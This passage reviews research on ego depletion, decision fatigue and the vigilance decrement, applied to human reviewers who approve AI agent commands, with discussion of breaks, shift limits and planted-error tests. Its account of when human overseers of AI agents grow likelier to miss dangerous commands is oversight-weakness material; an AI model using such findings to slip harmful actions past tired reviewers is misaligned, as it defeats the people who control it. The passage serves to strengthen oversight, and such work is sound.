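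This time the first task worked as intended, at least to some extent. The depletion group rated it much more difficult (d = 1.16) and felt somewhat more tired (d = 0.26). They also made more errors on the antisaccade task, but the effect was only 0.10, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.19. Given the spread of scores in these laboratories, that is one or two extra errors in 100 trials. The effect across the twelve laboratories was about a fifth of the medium effect that one laboratory had found with the same tasks.

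The third many-lab study came from researchers with a stake in the theory. Kathleen Vohs, who led it with Schmeichel, had worked on ego depletion with Baumeister for years. For *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021), experts on depletion proposed tasks they considered typical of the research, and the participating laboratories rated how well each would work. Outside advisers analysed the data before Vohs and Schmeichel saw them. The 36 laboratories tested 3,531 people, each using one of two procedures:

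- In 20 laboratories, everyone crossed out every "e" on a page for seven minutes. For the next eight minutes, the control group carried on and the depletion group followed a rule about nearby vowels. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to trace figures without lifting the pen, and most of the figures were impossible.
- In 16 laboratories, people wrote about a recent trip for five minutes. The depletion group had to avoid words containing "a" or "n". Everyone then estimated quantities such as the number of seeds in a watermelon.

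The overall effect was 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. Vohs and colleagues also compared the hypothesis of no effect with that of an effect of around 0.30, roughly halfway between the estimates from the 2010 meta-analysis and the 2016 replication. They found that the data were 4.4 times more likely if there was no effect, and concluded that depletion is less reliable than psychologists had assumed.

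These figures exclude 1,068 people, 30% of the sample, under rules the team had set in advance. The most common reasons included making too many mistakes in crossing out letters, using a phone and not being a native speaker. Excluding so many people is a concern in any experiment, because a hard task may exclude different people from an easy one, and the groups are then no longer comparable. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant. Baumeister complains that an editor made the team behind a many-lab study with mixed results put the favourable analysis in an online supplement. His description fits this study, but its abstract reports the result for the full sample. The choice of sample hardly matters to a designer, because 0.06 and 0.08 are both very small effects.

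The two procedures gave different results, though the difference could be chance. People who had crossed out letters by the harder rule stopped tracing 27 seconds sooner, after about 16 and a half minutes instead of almost 17 (d = 0.15), but made about as many attempts. The restricted writing task felt far harder than its control version (d = 3.09, compared with 0.46 for the letter task), yet it had almost no effect on the estimates (d = 0.01). If effort were enough to deplete people, the writing task should have had the larger effect.

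Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, offer another explanation, which is that estimating the number of seeds in a watermelon does not require self-control. Clinicians developed the estimation test to help detect conditions such as dementia. People score points for answers close to those of an earlier sample, even if those answers are wrong, and experience helps with some questions, such as how long it takes to iron a shirt. Englert and Bertrams also doubt that persisting with an impossible figure is better than stopping. These are good reasons to discount the estimation results. But experts on depletion had picked the test, and researchers had used it in earlier experiments that supported the theory, so those experiments are somewhat weaker evidence too.

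### Forty minutes instead of ten

After the 2021 study, Dang and colleagues suspected that the first tasks in this research were too short. Most, including those in their own study and Hagger's, had lasted less than ten minutes. Some participants might be worn out by then, while others were just warming up. Longer experiments had found larger effects. One of these, *Testing the ego-depletion effect in optimized conditions* (Radel, Gruet and Barzykowski, 2019), used an hour-long Stroop task.

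Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, tested the idea with 2,078 people in 14 samples, some in laboratories and some online. Participants first did a demanding antisaccade task for 30 to 40 minutes, then a Go/No-Go task, in which people press a key for one kind of signal and hold back for another. The effect size was between 0.31 and 0.35, and it varied little across samples beyond what chance would produce.

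| Many-lab study | Sample | First task | Second task | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and colleagues, 2016 | 23 labs, 2,141 people | Letter "e" with a vowel rule, under 10 minutes | Odd digit out | 0.04 |
| Dang and colleagues, 2021 | 12 labs, 1,775 people | Stroop, under 10 minutes | Antisaccade | 0.10 |
| Vohs and colleagues, 2021 | 36 labs, 3,531 people | Crossing out letters (8 minutes under the new rule) or restricted writing (5 minutes) | Tracing or estimating | 0.06 |
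| Dang and colleagues, 2025 | 14 samples, 2,078 people | Antisaccade, 30–40 minutes | Go/No-Go | 0.31 to 0.35 |

The longer first task is the obvious explanation for the larger effect, but the 2025 study also used a different pair of tasks. Both require people to stop themselves from responding, so the effect may depend partly on how similar they are. A cleaner test would assign people at random to 5, 20 or 40 minutes of the same work. If the control group spends 40 minutes on an easy version of the task, it is just as likely to be bored, so a difference between the groups points to the demands of the work. If the control group rests or starts the second task straight away, the difference could come from any long and tedious activity.

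### Two readings of the same result

Baumeister considers the matter settled. He thinks most researchers who found no effect hadn't depleted their participants' self-control, so they never tested the theory. He says he suggested several procedures for the 2016 study, but the organisers wanted something quick and computerised, and he ended up approving a task he knew nothing about. The 2025 study did tire its participants, and it found a larger effect than nearly any other many-lab study in social psychology.

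He is right that the 2016 study was a weak test, because its two groups felt about equally tired. The argument works less well for the two 2021 studies. In both, the depletion group found the first task clearly harder and felt more tired, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, yet the effect on the second task was no more than 0.10. One could reply that a quarter of a standard deviation is not much tiredness, and in an exploratory analysis Vohs and colleagues did find worse performance in the depletion group among those who felt more fatigued. But if "depleted" means tired enough to do worse, no experiment could count against the theory, so researchers need to decide beforehand how much tiredness counts as depletion.

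Inzlicht, who once studied ego depletion and became one of its best-known critics, also accepts the new finding. In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, he calls it "about as convincing as results get in psychology" and mentions that he has worked with Dang. But he thinks it shows ordinary mental fatigue, which psychologists have studied for over a century and which usually takes hours of effort to appear. The strength model made a bolder claim, that a few minutes of resisting a biscuit or making a hard choice would use up a special resource. A 40-minute task cannot confirm that claim. It also does not validate the hundreds of studies that reported effects of brief depletion on prejudice, impulse buying and much else, each of which researchers would have to run again.

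Inzlicht overstates his case when he writes that the large replications found nothing, since Dang and colleagues reported a small positive effect in 2021. Otherwise his reading fits the record better than Baumeister's. Baumeister says the failed replications didn't deplete people because ten minutes is too short, but many earlier experiments reported success with the same duration. A defender of ego depletion can't dismiss the null results for that reason and keep the positive ones.

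Baumeister now describes ego depletion as a kind of fatigue, and he and Inzlicht both expect long, demanding work to impair self-control. Baumeister thinks this happens because tired people protect a reserve of energy, while Inzlicht thinks they become less willing to make an effort. Neither the 2025 result nor the earlier ones show which explanation is right. Both explanations imply that a tired reviewer could do better for a while if the stakes were high enough, though Baumeister expects the reviewer to be even more tired afterwards.

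### Does it help to believe in willpower?

In 2010, Veronika Job, Carol Dweck and Gregory Walton reported that only people who believe willpower is limited become depleted. If so, an employer might protect its reviewers from depletion by teaching them that willpower does not run out.

The original study's statistics look wrong. Its 60 participants each did 24 difficult Stroop trials, and the published figures suggest that the analysis treated all 1,440 trials as independent observations. Answers from the same person resemble each other, so treating them as independent makes the result look far more certain than it is.

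Carruth, Ramos and Miyake (2023), in *Does willpower mindset really moderate the ego-depletion effect?*, repeated the study with 187 people and the same two tasks, crossing out letters and then Stroop. They found no depletion overall. Belief in limited willpower seemed to matter in one analysis of errors, but in the opposite direction: people who thought willpower was unlimited did worse after the harder task. That result disappeared when the team removed one control-group participant with an error rate of 61.5%.

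Carruth and colleagues acknowledge that their study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.41 or more. They also changed some details. Job suggested to them that the original had worked because the depletion group received a blurred text, which looked unprofessional and made people feel free to slack off. The 2010 paper does not give this reason for blurring the text, and nobody has tested the explanation by comparing blurred and sharp texts.

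A single failed replication of that size would be weak evidence, but there are others. Miyake and Carruth (2023), in *On the robustness and replicability of the moderating influence of willpower mindset*, identified 13 studies of the question, including their own and the original. Eight found no influence of belief, and six of those eight were preregistered. Of the other five, two found the reverse of the original result, two were ambiguous and only one clearly confirmed it. The evidence for the original result is too weak for a designer to base a training course on it.

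### Four checks for a replication record

The history of ego depletion suggests four questions to ask about any psychological finding before using it in oversight.

| Question | What to look for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Was the exposure strong enough? | A separate measure of the intended state, such as rated tiredness | The groups barely differ on it |
| Is the outcome one you care about? | A task that shares a relevant demand with the job and that responds to known causes of poor performance | Scores depend mostly on prior knowledge, or trying longer is not clearly better |
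| Who chose the tasks, and when? | Agreement between supporters and sceptics before data collection | Objections to the tasks appear only after the results |
| How large is the effect once bias is removed? | The estimate and interval from preregistered, many-lab work | The case rests on an average of small published studies |

The first question requires the most care, because how strong the task should be depends on how the finding will be used. A ten-minute task is a poor way to find out whether self-control can ever run low. But if a designer wants to know whether reviewers get worse after ten minutes of hard work, that is the right length, and the null results are informative. The second question also requires care. Go/No-Go partly resembles approving commands, since both require people to hold back a response they make repeatedly. In the laboratory, though, the signal to stop is obvious,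 whereas a reviewer has to work out that a command is dangerous before withholding approval.

A designer can't answer any of the four questions from statistical significance. The 2021 effect of 0.10 was significant and the effect of 0.06 was not, but their intervals overlap almost entirely, and the two studies have the same implications for design.

### After a few hard decisions, and after 40 minutes

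The three many-lab studies with short tasks estimated the effect of brief effort at between 0.04 and 0.10, and the highest value in any of their overall intervals is 0.19. In the invented example of planted errors, where rested reviewers catch 80 of 100 and the standard deviation is 9, a reviewer who has just worked through a few difficult approvals would miss about one more error in 100 if the effect were 0.10, and fewer than two more if it were 0.19. These results give no good reason for a compulsory pause after every few hard decisions, or for a rule that moves difficult cases to the start of the queue.

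Even this small effect may not carry over to decisions. None of the four many-lab studies used hard choices as the first task. Participants instead crossed out letters, named colours, wrote without using certain letters, or looked away from a flash. The link to choosing comes from the 1998 experiment, other small studies and the claim that all self-control draws on one supply, which is the part of the theory in most doubt. A paper that cites "decision fatigue" to explain why a reviewer approved a command after several earlier decisions therefore relies on the weakest part of the record.

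For a reviewer who has done 40 minutes of demanding work without a pause, however, the best current estimate is an effect of about a third of a standard deviation, or three more missed errors out of 100 in the same example. That is enough for a large organisation to plan for, but not enough to judge any one reviewer by. The estimate comes from a single project that used one pair of tasks.

The estimate applies only if the work is demanding throughout. Reading complicated code changes for 40 minutes might qualify. Clicking through harmless prompts for 40 minutes probably does not, although reviewers may become careless for other reasons. A decline after 40 minutes also does not show that a five-minute break would reverse it, or that switching to another task would work equally well.

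An organisation can test whether breaks help its own reviewers by planting errors late in long sessions, with and without a break beforehand. Inzlicht calculates that a study needs about 320 people, 160 in each group, to detect an effect of the size found in 2025. A trial with 20 reviewers in each group would probably miss an effect of this size, so a null result would not be a reason to abandon breaks. Testing each reviewer under both conditions, in random order, would reduce the number needed.

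## Fatigue over a working day

A reviewer's day is much longer than the 40-minute task that impaired self-control in the 2025 many-lab study. Mental fatigue is tiredness after long mental work, with a reduced willingness or ability to make an effort. Decision fatigue is a narrower idea, which Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, define as a tendency to make less effortful decisions as the burden of a long period of decision-making builds up. The evidence about whole working days comes mainly from records of people at their jobs, such as judges, doctors and nurses. Their decisions are real, but they weren't randomly assigned to be tired, so a change in their decisions may come from something else that changed during the day.

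### Less able or less willing

One explanation of mental fatigue is that long work reduces capacity, so tired reviewers cannot analyse a command as well as usual, however hard they try. The other is that they still can but have become less willing to make the effort. Inzlicht and Schmeichel also proposed this second explanation for ego depletion, and according to Inzlicht, the dominant theories of fatigue favour it.

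Extra pay helps to show whether tired reviewers have lost capacity or are only less willing to make the effort. Suppose reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors when rested and 77 when tired, and a bonus for each catch raises the rested group to 84. A large enough bonus should also bring the tired group to about 84 if they were only less willing, but they should stay behind if they had lost capacity. The rested group has to get the bonus too, because money may make everyone more careful. A break should help under either explanation, so an improvement after lunch is little evidence for one over the other.

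Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, base their predictions on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people gather information only while it is worth the effort. Fatigue raises the cost of that effort, so tired people gather less and rely more on what they already expect. Applied to a reviewer who faces a dangerous command, the theory gives

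chance of refusing = r·e^(v/c) ÷ [r·e^(v/c) + (1 − r)]

The share of commands that the reviewer refuses is r, the value to the reviewer of a correct refusal is v, and c is how much effort attention takes. If r is 3% and v/c is 6, both invented values, the reviewer refuses the dangerous command 93% of the time. If tiredness raises c by half and r stays the same, v/c falls to 4 and the chance of refusal falls to 63%. Raising v by half would restore it to 93%, which is what the willingness account predicts about pay.

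### The parole judges

The best-known field evidence for decision fatigue comes from parole hearings in Israel. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days. Each judge ruled on 14 to 35 cases a day, spending about six minutes on each, with breaks for a morning snack and lunch. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of each session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break.

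Danziger and colleagues suggest that judges who had made many decisions fell back on the easier option of leaving the prisoner's situation unchanged. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for the others, and their written verdicts were almost twice as long. Nearly half of the rulings the researchers counted as refusals were postponements.

The first objection was that judges did not hear the cases in random order. Danziger and colleagues had written that the order depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and that judges knew nothing about the next case when they decided to take a break. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and reported that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session. Such prisoners are also less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained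 when they controlled for whether the prisoner had a lawyer. But Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not say whether the decline was still as large.

Glöckner's own objection is to the size of the drop. A fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to a d of 1.96, more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect and several times the effect found in any many-lab study of ego depletion. People in the room should notice a change that big, but when Danziger and colleagues described the pattern to 16 parole board members, none recognised it.

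Glöckner looked for another explanation by simulating a judge who never tires but has a rough time limit for each session. If a case would overrun the limit, the judge saves it until after the break. Favourable rulings take longer, so they are more likely to overrun. With five minutes left, 46% of the cases heading for refusal would still fit, but only 12% of those heading for a favourable ruling would. Favourable rulings therefore make up only about 13% of the cases that fit into those five minutes, compared with 36% of all cases in the simulation. The postponed cases open the next session, so the share of favourable rulings jumps after the meal. Within a session, that share fell about as steeply in the simulation as in the real data.

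This explanation works only if the judge has some idea of how long the next case will take. When Glöckner removed that foresight from the simulation, a drop of roughly 15% remained. It remained only because the simulation copied two features of the original data: the analysis left out the last 5% of cases, and each ruling tended to resemble the one before.

In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), two of whom had worked on the 2011 study, returned to the question with 804 newly collected rulings from the same setting. The share of prisoners released fell from about 60% to about 30% over a session. After adjustment for other factors, it fell by 1.4 percentage points for each later place in the session. Prisoners heard later were again less likely to have a lawyer, but the decline persisted when the researchers reweighted the data to remove that difference.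 Late cases took about as long as early ones, which does not fit Glöckner's explanation.

The new data make a moderate decline more believable and a fall to zero less so. It is still unclear how the order of cases was set. Officials told Meier and colleagues that the prison service set it at random, except when late vans or lawyers forced changes, which differs from the 2011 account. Neither study shows that fatigue caused the decline, because neither measured tiredness and every break included food.

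### Clinicians late in the day

Inzlicht cites two medical findings as proof that hours of work have consistent effects. Doctors prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics at the end of a long day, and medical workers are less likely to clean their hands at the end of a 12-hour shift. Linder and colleagues reported the first finding in 2014, and *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* gives the usual interpretation, which is that writing a prescription takes less thought, satisfies the patient and keeps the appointment short. But a doctor who is running late has the same reason to keep appointments short, whether tired or not. Hand cleaning is more like a reviewer's work, since it is a routine precaution that people can skip without any immediate consequence. But staff may also skip it because the ward has become busier, so the hour alone cannot show whether fatigue or workload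 explains either finding.

Some radiologists' decisions also change during the day. *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* (2022), a news report from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study of more than 97,000 screening exams at 12 offices in Rhode Island. Over 40,000 of the exams used tomosynthesis, which produces hundreds of images per patient instead of the four in a standard mammogram. Among radiologists with five years of experience or less, the odds of recalling a tomosynthesis patient for more imaging rose by 11.5% with every hour. At that rate, a radiologist who recalled 9% of patients at the start of the day would recall about 13% four hours later. More experienced radiologists showed no such rise.

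The study used existing records and did not assign exams to hours at random. An increase in recalls alone does not show whether sensitivity fell or the criterion loosened.

Surgeons appeared to become more reluctant to operate as their shifts went on. In a 2019 paper quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist, Persson and colleagues estimated that the odds of scheduling an operation fell by 10.5% with each further appointment in a doctor's shift. The share of patients scheduled for surgery dropped from about 40% to 20% over half a day. Gustav Tinghög, one of the researchers, said in a 2019 Linköping University announcement that repeated decisions affect medical decision-making too. But clinics usually book appointments in advance, and the patients they schedule late in a shift may differ from those they schedule early.

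*Clinical decisions and time since rest break*, another observational study from 2019, examined about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on a Scottish medical helpline. The longer the nurses had worked since their last break, the more likely they were to refer callers to another health professional the same day.

### The Swedish helpline test

Persson and Tinghög later joined Andersson and Lindberg in a stricter test on a similar helpline in Sweden. They explored 203,100 earlier judgements to find fair comparisons, then preregistered the test. A journal accepted the plan before they had access to the new data, which covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses. They predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings, because sending a patient to be seen is safer than asking more questions. They also expected tired nurses to more often choose the rating they most commonly gave for each type of complaint.

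The main comparison used the hours when the morning and afternoon shifts overlapped. By then, morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while afternoon nurses had worked for just over half an hour and taken about four. The same pool of nurses staffed both shifts. The system assigned incoming calls to nurses essentially at random, so any difference in how the two groups rated calls was unlikely to come from the callers.

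Across 9,648 such calls, the tired nurses' urgency ratings were higher by d = 0.05, with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.10. A second comparison covered busy runs of at least five calls before and after a break of 8 to 40 minutes. Ratings were slightly lower before the break (d = −0.04), the opposite of the prediction. Use of personal defaults showed no clear change in either comparison.

Andersson and colleagues report that their data were at least 22 times more likely if there was no effect than if their predictions were right. That ratio exaggerates the evidence, because their analysis treated enormous effects as plausible in advance, which makes any small estimate count heavily in favour of zero. The intervals are more informative, and in the overlap comparison they largely rule out an effect on urgency larger than 0.10, half the size the study was designed to detect.

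The study did not measure whether the ratings were correct. If tired nurses overrated some patients and underrated others, the average rating could stay the same while mistakes increased. The study also did not measure how tired the nurses felt, and software guided them through each caller's symptoms, which may have prevented lapses. Still, it is the best test of decision fatigue among these field studies because it had a fixed plan and nearly random assignment of cases.

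| Study | Sample | Outcome | Change | Order as good as random? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danziger and colleagues | 1,112 rulings | Favourable ruling | 65% to nearly zero within a session | Disputed |
| Meier and colleagues | 804 rulings | Parole granted | 60% to about 30% within a session | Mostly, but fewer lawyers later |
| Radiologists, from RSNA | Over 97,000 exams | Recall for more imaging | Odds up 11.5% an hour for less experienced readers using tomosynthesis | No |
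| Surgeons, from Healthcare Economist | Appointments with surgeons | Operation scheduled | Odds down 10.5% per appointment | No |
| Andersson and colleagues, shift overlap | 9,648 calls | Urgency rating | d = 0.05 | Yes |
| Andersson and colleagues, breaks | 3,794 rated calls | Urgency rating | d = −0.04 before a break | Nearly, as the calls were close in time |

### What else changes by the hour

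The Swedish data also contain a pattern that could easily be mistaken for decision fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at six in the evening and 21.1% at midnight. Andersson and colleagues think the likely causes are changes in the kinds of calls and in which clinics are open. Comparing tired and fresh people who draw cases from the same queue at the same time controls for both.

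Workload can also build up during a day and change decisions without any accumulated tiredness. Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking versus Doing*, studied emergency physicians under different levels of cognitive load. The same physician admitted 28% more patients of the same kind to hospital when load was in its highest tenth than in its lowest. Under high load, physicians also ordered more tests overall but fewer of the uncommon, targeted ones. If an emergency department fills up every afternoon, researchers who record only the hour may mistake this effect for fatigue. They need to record both the current load and the hours worked, and compare people who differ in only one.

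Time pressure before a break causes the problem in Glöckner's simulation. Researchers can prevent it by fixing the order of cases and the number before each break, so that nobody can put off a long case. Where people choose their own order, that choice, rather than fatigue, may explain the result. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, in which financial analysts became less accurate when they issued many in a day. Forecasts, unlike parole rulings, can be checked against a right answer, but analysts may leave the companies they find hardest until last.

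Almost any change in behaviour can look like fatigue in hindsight. Researchers have taken it as a sign of tiredness when judges refused more requests, surgeons scheduled fewer operations, and radiologists recalled more patients. Andersson and colleagues left call length out of their main tests because fatigue might shorten calls, if nurses asked fewer questions, or lengthen them, if nurses needed longer to understand the answers. Calls were very slightly longer before breaks but very slightly shorter late in nurses' shifts. A researcher who chose a comparison after seeing the data could have reported either result as decision fatigue.

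### Breaks, shift limits and people who approve commands

The evidence for breaks is weaker than the number of recommendations implies. Meier and colleagues propose mandatory breaks for judges, and the RSNA report suggests that regular breaks may help radiologists, but neither study tested the breaks it recommended. The judges chose when to stop, so the jump after meals may partly reflect which cases they left until later. In the Swedish study, breaks made no clear difference to nurses' ratings. None of these studies assigned some workers to take breaks and others to keep working.

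The evidence on shift limits has a similar gap. The Swedish overlap comparison covers people who have worked about six and a half hours during the day, so it cannot show that a tenth or twelfth hour is safe. Night work adds the separate problem of sleepiness. The fall in hand cleaning over 12-hour shifts is a reason for concern about very long days, but it does not establish when reviewers should stop.

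The field studies give no good reason to assume that the judgement of people who approve agent actions deteriorates sharply by mid-afternoon, but they don't guarantee that it stays steady either. A Swedish nurse took about 21 calls in a typical shift, each from a new person with a new problem, whereas some of Anthropic's testers answered more than 50 prompts in one session. Results from varied, absorbing cases may not carry over to a long run of similar, mostly harmless prompts.

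The parole study is a particularly poor basis for predicting careless approvals, because the judges became more likely to refuse. Using it that way relies on the general theory that decision fatigue pushes people toward the easy choice, a theory that did badly in the Swedish test. It also assumes that refusal was the easy choice for judges and that approval is the easy choice for reviewers, which is plausible, since a refused command usually means more work.

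Short breaks are inexpensive and good for the people who take them, so an organisation can reasonably provide them without proof that they prevent errors. But it should not count them as a safeguard in a safety argument until it has tested them. The findings on emergency physicians also suggest limiting how many agents one person supervises at once, although nobody knows whether an overloaded reviewer would become more cautious, as the physicians did, or less cautious.

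An organisation with staggered shifts can copy the Swedish design. It would assign incoming commands at random to the reviewers on duty, plant the same dangerous commands among those sent to reviewers in their first and seventh hours, and count both the dangerous commands they approve and the safe ones they block. Unlike the Swedish records, these results would show whether tired reviewers make more mistakes.

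## Vigilance in the laboratory and at work

A reviewer can begin to miss dangerous actions early in a shift. In laboratory experiments, people who watch for rare events usually detect fewer of them as time passes, often within half an hour and sometimes within minutes. Researchers have found this vigilance decrement far more consistently than ego depletion or decision fatigue. But the largest study of professionals who do such work, which covered the breast X-rays of more than a million women, found no clear sign of it. Designers therefore need to know which features of a task cause it.

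### Mackworth's clock

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the task he built to imitate the airmen's job. A thin clock hand moved round a blank white background in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump. Observers watched for two hours and reported the double jumps. Their detection rate dropped steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Mackworth published the results in 1948 and recommended limiting such watches to 30 minutes.

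Mackworth also looked for remedies, which Klein and Feltmate (2025) summarise in *The vigilance decrement*, their review of the 75 years since. A telephone call during the watch, a half-hour break, or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect, which is evidence against any safeguard that consists of telling overseers to stay alert.

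### How fast, how far and in which tasks

The half-hour figure comes from Mackworth's clock test. Skinner and Giesbrecht recommend a task in which people watch a stream of images, most shown for 0.8 seconds, and report the few shown for 1.12 seconds. Detection in this task drops within three minutes. Most studies that track the decline closely find, as Mackworth did, that detection falls steeply at first and then levels off.

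The usual estimate of the decline in sensitivity comes from a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, which covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. It found an average fall of 0.71 between the first and last periods of a watch. This figure is not comparable with the d of about a third for 40 minutes of demanding work, because See and colleagues divided the fall by the variation left over within people. That variation is normally smaller than the differences between people, so the same decline produces a larger number. John Swets, who helped to develop signal detection theory, reviewed the experiments of the 1970s and gave a more tangible estimate of about 20% for the cases where sensitivity fell significantly.

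In 1979, Raja Parasuraman tested the effects of pace and memory load. People listened to a series of sounds, at either 15 or 30 a minute. In one version, each sound was a burst of noise and the target was a burst with a tone in it. In the other, each sound was a tone and the target was slightly louder than usual, so listeners had to remember the usual loudness. Listeners detected fewer targets over time in all four combinations, but their sensitivity fell only when the sounds came fast and they had to rely on memory.

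The 1995 meta-analysis only partly fits Parasuraman's account. When people had to compare sights or sounds with a remembered standard, they lost more sensitivity on average at fast rates (0.72) than at slow ones (0.38), as Parasuraman would expect. When they did not need to remember a standard, they lost more at slow rates (0.91) than at fast ones (0.74), although the 0.91 comes from only seven conditions. Faint signals probably make the decline worse too. In *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) cite a large literature that supports this, but they acknowledge that signal strength did not predict the loss of sensitivity in the 1995 analysis.

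In 1971, Donald Broadbent reviewed the experiments done so far and concluded that detection declines when signals are brief, but not when they stay in view. This may be the most useful distinction for oversight.

### What declines

In 1963, two teams applied signal detection theory to vigilance and reached opposite conclusions. Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers adopted a stricter criterion but their sensitivity did not change. Jane Mackworth and a colleague, whose observers watched for a brief pause in a moving clock hand, found that sensitivity fell. Opinion has shifted between these positions ever since. Swets concluded in the 1970s that a stricter criterion was the consistent result, but See and colleagues concluded in 1995 that loss of sensitivity was widespread.

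Some of those losses may be artefacts of scoring. Suppose an observer detects 80% of targets and raises false alarms on 1% of non-targets, which gives a d′ of 3.17. The observer then becomes stricter but no less sensitive. Hits fall to 63% and false alarms to about 0.24%, so a block of 100 non-targets will usually produce no false alarms. The standard correction replaces that zero with a small value such as 1%, which lowers the calculated d′ to 2.67 even though the observer's sensitivity has not changed.

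In 2016, Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that this problem undermines much of the modern evidence. In their experiment, people looked for words that named four-legged animals. For one group, some of the other words were lures, which named animals without four legs and attracted more false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to fall when the researchers pooled all the non-targets, but only the criterion changed when they compared targets with lures alone.

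Fraulini and colleagues replied that the word task was unsuitable for testing vigilance, and that decades of experiments had found losses on two measures of sensitivity. They added that a shortage of false alarms also distorts estimates of the criterion, so it is no reason to prefer one explanation over the other. They are right, but this means the older data cannot settle the question for either side. The agreement between the two measures is also weaker evidence of a real loss of sensitivity than it seems. Klein and Feltmate describe simulations in which one of them, A′, fell whenever the criterion moved away from neutral, even though true sensitivity was constant.

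Lapses of attention can also look like a loss of sensitivity. The reviewer in the earlier example, who blocks 80% of dangerous actions and 10% of safe ones, has a d′ of 2.1 and a c of 0.2. If that reviewer daydreams for a quarter of the session and approves everything during that time, the rates fall to 60% and 7.5%. The formulas then give a d′ of 1.7 and a c of 0.6, as if the reviewer had become less sensitive and more reluctant to block. Yet the reviewer's judgement during the other three quarters of the session has not changed.

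A newer method separates these causes by varying how obvious the target is and plotting the share of "yes" answers against it. A stricter criterion shifts the curve towards more obvious targets. A loss of sensitivity makes the curve less steep, and lapses lower its top, because inattentive people miss even obvious targets. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) used this method and found all three changes in 99 young adults. A preregistered replication, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023), attributed most of the decline to changes in the criterion and to lapses.

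McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, then tested 356 people under conditions meant to encourage a loss of sensitivity, with 40 displays a minute embedded in visual noise. Participants' criterion became stricter and their lapses increased, but the evidence was strongly against any loss of sensitivity. The researchers traced the apparent loss in 2021 to a badly specified statistical model.

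Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, found a similar result with a different method. Their participants had to judge every image as short or long, so failures to answer could be counted separately. Over blocks of about five minutes, the criterion rose and sensitivity did not clearly change. People skipped more images as time passed, but this did not explain the change in criterion.

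On this evidence, a stricter criterion and lapses probably cause most of the decline in most tasks. Klein and Feltmate still think it would be wrong to conclude that sensitivity never declines, and at least one recent experiment supports them, with false alarms rising as hits fell.

### Tests of the explanations

That experiment was part of a test of why performance falls. According to resource theory, watching is hard work that drains a limited mental supply faster than it refills. The idea resembles the strength model of self-control, but it has its own evidence. People rate vigilance tasks as demanding and stressful, and blood flow in the brain slows during a watch, more so when the task loads memory. The slowing is weaker evidence than it first appears, because it could also happen if people were making less effort.

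In a boredom account, performance declines instead because keeping watch gives people too little to do and their minds wander. If boredom were the only cause, the slowest and easiest tasks should produce the worst declines, but they generally do not. In effort-allocation accounts, people keep their full capacity but gradually devote more of it to other thoughts because watching brings little reward.

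Expectations may also explain why the criterion changes. Observers often overestimate how common targets are at first, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. A. Craig's analysis of 30 published studies supported this explanation. Fraulini and colleagues note that Craig blamed poor training, which suggests that some of the decline would disappear if observers knew the rate from the start.

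Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, looked for a prediction that would distinguish draining from reallocation. Under either account, feedback might encourage people to try harder and so raise their performance throughout. But feedback doesn't give people rest, so if a supply is draining, people who receive feedback should still decline as steeply as everyone else. If they are only reallocating their effort, they could hold it steady.

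Their participants watched for a zero among Ds and backward Ds. About once a second, a character appeared for 40 milliseconds, and one in six was a zero. After every 90 characters, everyone had a ten-second pause, during which the feedback group saw an accuracy score.

| Experiment | Participants | Length | Fall in sensitivity without feedback | Fall with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 595 students | 9 minutes | 0.60 | None |
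| 2 | 99 students | 18 minutes | 1.09 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 281 students at a more selective university | 18 minutes | Significant | Significant, no clear difference |

The last two columns show the average fall divided by how much that fall varied from person to person, so a fall of 1.09 does not mean that d′ itself dropped by 1.09. The result of the first experiment slightly overstates the benefit of feedback, because the feedback group improved after its first score. From the second block onwards, that group declined by 0.27, compared with 0.50 in the other group. In the second experiment, false alarms rose by about 0.4 percentage points per block. Neither lapses nor a stricter criterion would raise them, so at least some of the loss of sensitivity looks real.

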